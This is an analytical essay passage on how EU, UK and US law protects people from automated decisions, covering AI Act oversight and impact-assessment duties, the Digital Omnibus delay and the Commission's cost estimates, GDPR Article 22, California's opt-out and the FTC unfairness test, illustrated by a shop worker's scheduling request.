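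Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the company that develops a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override or ignore an output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must give this job to people with the necessary training, competence and authority. These duties keep someone in a position to intervene, but they do not entitle a worker to speak to that person, who might work in a head office and never hear how a decision affected her.

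Article 27 requires some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. It applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, lenders that use AI to judge creditworthiness, and insurers that use it to price life and health cover. They must describe:

- how they will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups it is likely to affect, and what specific harm it could do them
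- how people will oversee it, and what happens if something goes wrong, including how to complain

Article 27 of the EU AI Act would require a public hospital to assess software that evaluates its nurses, but not a private warehouse using similar software on its workers. The organisation sends the results to the market surveillance authority. The article does not require the benefits to exceed the harm, and it sets no level of risk that automatically stops a project. The requirement's value depends on whether writing the assessment, or knowing the authority will read it, leads managers to change their plans.

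None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, says the duties for high-risk AI built into products will apply from 2 August 2028.

### What the Commission counted before the postponement

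The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment of the amendment. In the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), officials estimated that their proposed changes to the AI Act would save about €297 million to €433 million a year. The delay accounted for €68 million to €204 million of this. The staff reasoned that without agreed technical standards, compliance would cost 34% more, and multiplied that percentage by earlier estimates of the total cost:

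0.34 × (€100 million to €500 million for compliance + €100 million for verification) = €68 million to €204 million

The 34% came from a survey in which 40% of companies gave no figure. The Commission does not show how it averaged the answers, but the result matches a calculation that counts those companies as expecting no increase. Leaving them out would raise the average to about 57% and the saving to between €113 million and €340 million. Counting missing answers as zero can evidently lower estimates for business as well as for autonomy.

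The largest single saving, about €223 million a year, came from ending companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI well enough. The Commission argued that the duty did not achieve its objective and proposed that governments encourage staff training instead. The duty was one of the few parts of the AI Act aimed at competence. The estimate includes the cost of training but not the value of what staff would have learned.

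The Commission accepted that postponement could delay the protection of fundamental rights, but called this proportionate because applying the rules on time might be impossible or extremely expensive. It did not quantify the effects on rights or estimate how many people would wait for protection. A breakeven calculation would have helped. If the postponed duties protected 10 million workers and nobody else, the delay would be worthwhile as long as each worker valued a year's protection at less than €7 to €20.

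In the same document, the Commission puts a monetary value on even small losses of time. It assumes that Europeans spend 3.5 seconds on each cookie banner, the pop-up that asks permission to track them online. At 85 banners a month for about 337 million people, this comes to 334 million hours a year, worth €11.2 billion at average wages. Because most browsing is for leisure, the Commission then reduces the value to between 30% and 70% of that sum. It gives the upper figure as €5.6 billion, although 70% of €11.2 billion is €7.8 billion.

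The public announcement also did not convey the uncertainty in the staff's estimate. The staff expected the whole digital package to save businesses "at least" €5 billion by 2029, whereas the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) announced savings of "up to" €5 billion.

Critics attacked both the procedure and the result. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, rejected the argument that the changes needed no impact assessment because they were merely technical. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the savings estimates simplistic and one-sided. In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi objects that lawmakers weakened safeguards that had not yet begun to apply.

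The Commission has a reasonable answer on timing. Standards were late and some countries had not set up their supervisory authorities, so a duty that took effect in August 2026 might have protected few people. Officials could have supported this claim about the baseline by estimating how many employers would have complied.

### Rights against automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as an online refusal of credit. Britain loosened this right in 2025. Under the EU rule, organisations may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it with safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Where they rely on a contract or consent, the person can at least ask for human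 intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

The word "solely" lets an employer avoid the rule by having a manager approve whatever the software recommends. European data protection authorities say the human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone able to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed another gap by holding that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. But a single shift assignment would rarely have a "similarly significant" effect, even if a hundred assignments together determine whether a worker can look after her mother.

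The Commission has also proposed letting an organisation treat automation as necessary for a contract even when a human could have made the decision. The rights to human review would remain. Commission staff described the change as a clarification and said they could not give precise figures for the savings from the proposed GDPR changes, so the benefits to business were also described in words rather than precise figures. An early draft from the member states appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their position in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and will next negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Article 22 remains unchanged until those negotiations end.

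The priced benefits of California's rules came entirely from avoided cybercrime, but the rules also give people a right to opt out of some automated decisions from 1 January 2027. The right covers significant decisions about matters such as loans, housing, education, health care and employment, when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. An employer is also exempt if it uses the technology only to assign work, as the shop assistant's scheduling software does, or to set pay, provided the technology works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate.

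An opt-out also protects people's control only if they use it. Someone who doesn't opt out because she is used to the software, or because she fears her manager will think her difficult, loses that control even though she still has the right.

### The American unfairness test

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law in the United States, can act against "unfair" business practices. Since 1994 the statute has required that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The test therefore combines two conditions that resemble the threshold of a ban with a cost-benefit comparison.

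Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. In 1988 a federal appeals court accepted this reasoning in a case against the pest control company Orkin, which had raised fees its contracts promised to keep fixed. About 207,000 customers paid over $7 million extra, or roughly $34 each. By adding up these small losses, the FTC avoided the problem created by the European guidelines, which require a significant effect on each person.

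The rules on subjective harm are much less favourable to autonomy. According to the 1980 statement, substantial injury usually involves money or risks to health and safety, and emotional or other subjective harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. This was partly to stop officials from banning advertisements that merely offend people's tastes. Courts have counted some harm beyond lost money. In a 2010 case about fraudulent online cheques, an appeals court counted the time and effort victims spent recovering their losses. In 2016 another appeals court doubted whether exposing private medical data could count without some tangible harm, though it later decided the case on other grounds.

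An app that took 20 minutes from each of 10 million users might therefore qualify more easily than one that weakened their judgement. Even if the FTC proved a loss of judgement, the company could reply that users were free to stop. That defence is weak when the loss is gradual, because people cannot reasonably avoid a loss they have no means of noticing. The company could also point to the app's benefits, and the FTC would again have to compare a productivity gain with a loss that has no price.

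The shop assistant who wants her Saturday off would get little from any of these laws:

| Law | What it requires | Can economic benefits outweigh the harm? | Her Saturday shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulation or exploitation likely to cause significant harm | No | Not covered, since nobody manipulated her |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Effective oversight of a high-risk system | No, but oversight need only be proportionate to the risk | Perhaps from December 2027, with no right to ask |
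| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with a significant effect | No, but a contract, law or consent can permit it | Probably too minor by itself |
| California's opt-out | A significant decision that technology makes in place of a human | No, but there are exceptions | Excluded as assignment of work |
| US unfairness test | Substantial injury that consumers cannot avoid | Yes | Probably not covered, since she is not a consumer |

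### Trade-offs inside a limit

Defenders of legal limits can accept that these thresholds and exceptions are compromises. Lawmakers made them once and in public, whereas a cost-benefit test would reopen the question every time a company had a profitable new product. Limits also protect people who could not afford to buy back their control, and they answer Raz's objection that some goods should not have a price. Once adopted, the example rule would set such a limit, because an employer could not refuse to reconsider a shift on the grounds that refusing saved money.

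Critics reply that setting a limit can still involve weighing interests, only less openly. When lawmakers exempted the assignment of work in California, or moved the European duties to December 2027, they decided that some protection was not worth the burden. Unlike an analyst, they did not have to state how much they valued that protection. Firm limits can also take away things people want. Banning every chatbot that encourages attachment would deprive some lonely people of company they had chosen, which is a reason to keep the threshold for a ban high and use milder duties below it.

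Lawmakers could limit diffuse loss by setting a threshold for the total. American air quality standards, for example, cap pollution in the air without requiring proof that any one person fell ill. A similar limit might require that at least 55% of workers nationwide be able to get a human to change an automated decision. No single employer would be responsible for the national share, so the government would still need to impose a duty on each employer, such as the example rule.

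Economists keep a role even where the limit is firm. They can look for the option with the lowest cost C among those that provide at least the required protection L:

minimise C(x) subject to P(x) ≥ L

where x is a way of complying and P(x) is the protection it provides. Suppose the example rule requires that at least 90% of workers' requests reach, within five days, a person who is free to change the decision. The figures below are illustrative.

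| Way of complying | Cost a year | Requests that reach such a person in time |
|---|---|---|
| Each employer's own managers | £400 million | 98% |
| Shared review offices | £330 million | 95% |
| Software explains the decision and a supervisor signs it | £120 million | 15% |

The third option is cheapest but breaks the limit, so the regulator should choose the shared offices and save £70 million. Raising the requirement to 96% would rule out the shared offices. The extra £70 million would then get 6,000 more of the 200,000 requests to someone with the power to act, at almost £11,700 each. A regulator can publish that figure when the limit is being set, so lawmakers know what the last few percentage points cost.

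The calculation also shows that the law's wording matters. If the law had required only "a human response", the supervisor's signature would have been enough. That would have cost £120 million, a little over a third of the cost of the shared offices, but about 170,000 requests a year would never have reached anyone free to change the rota in time.
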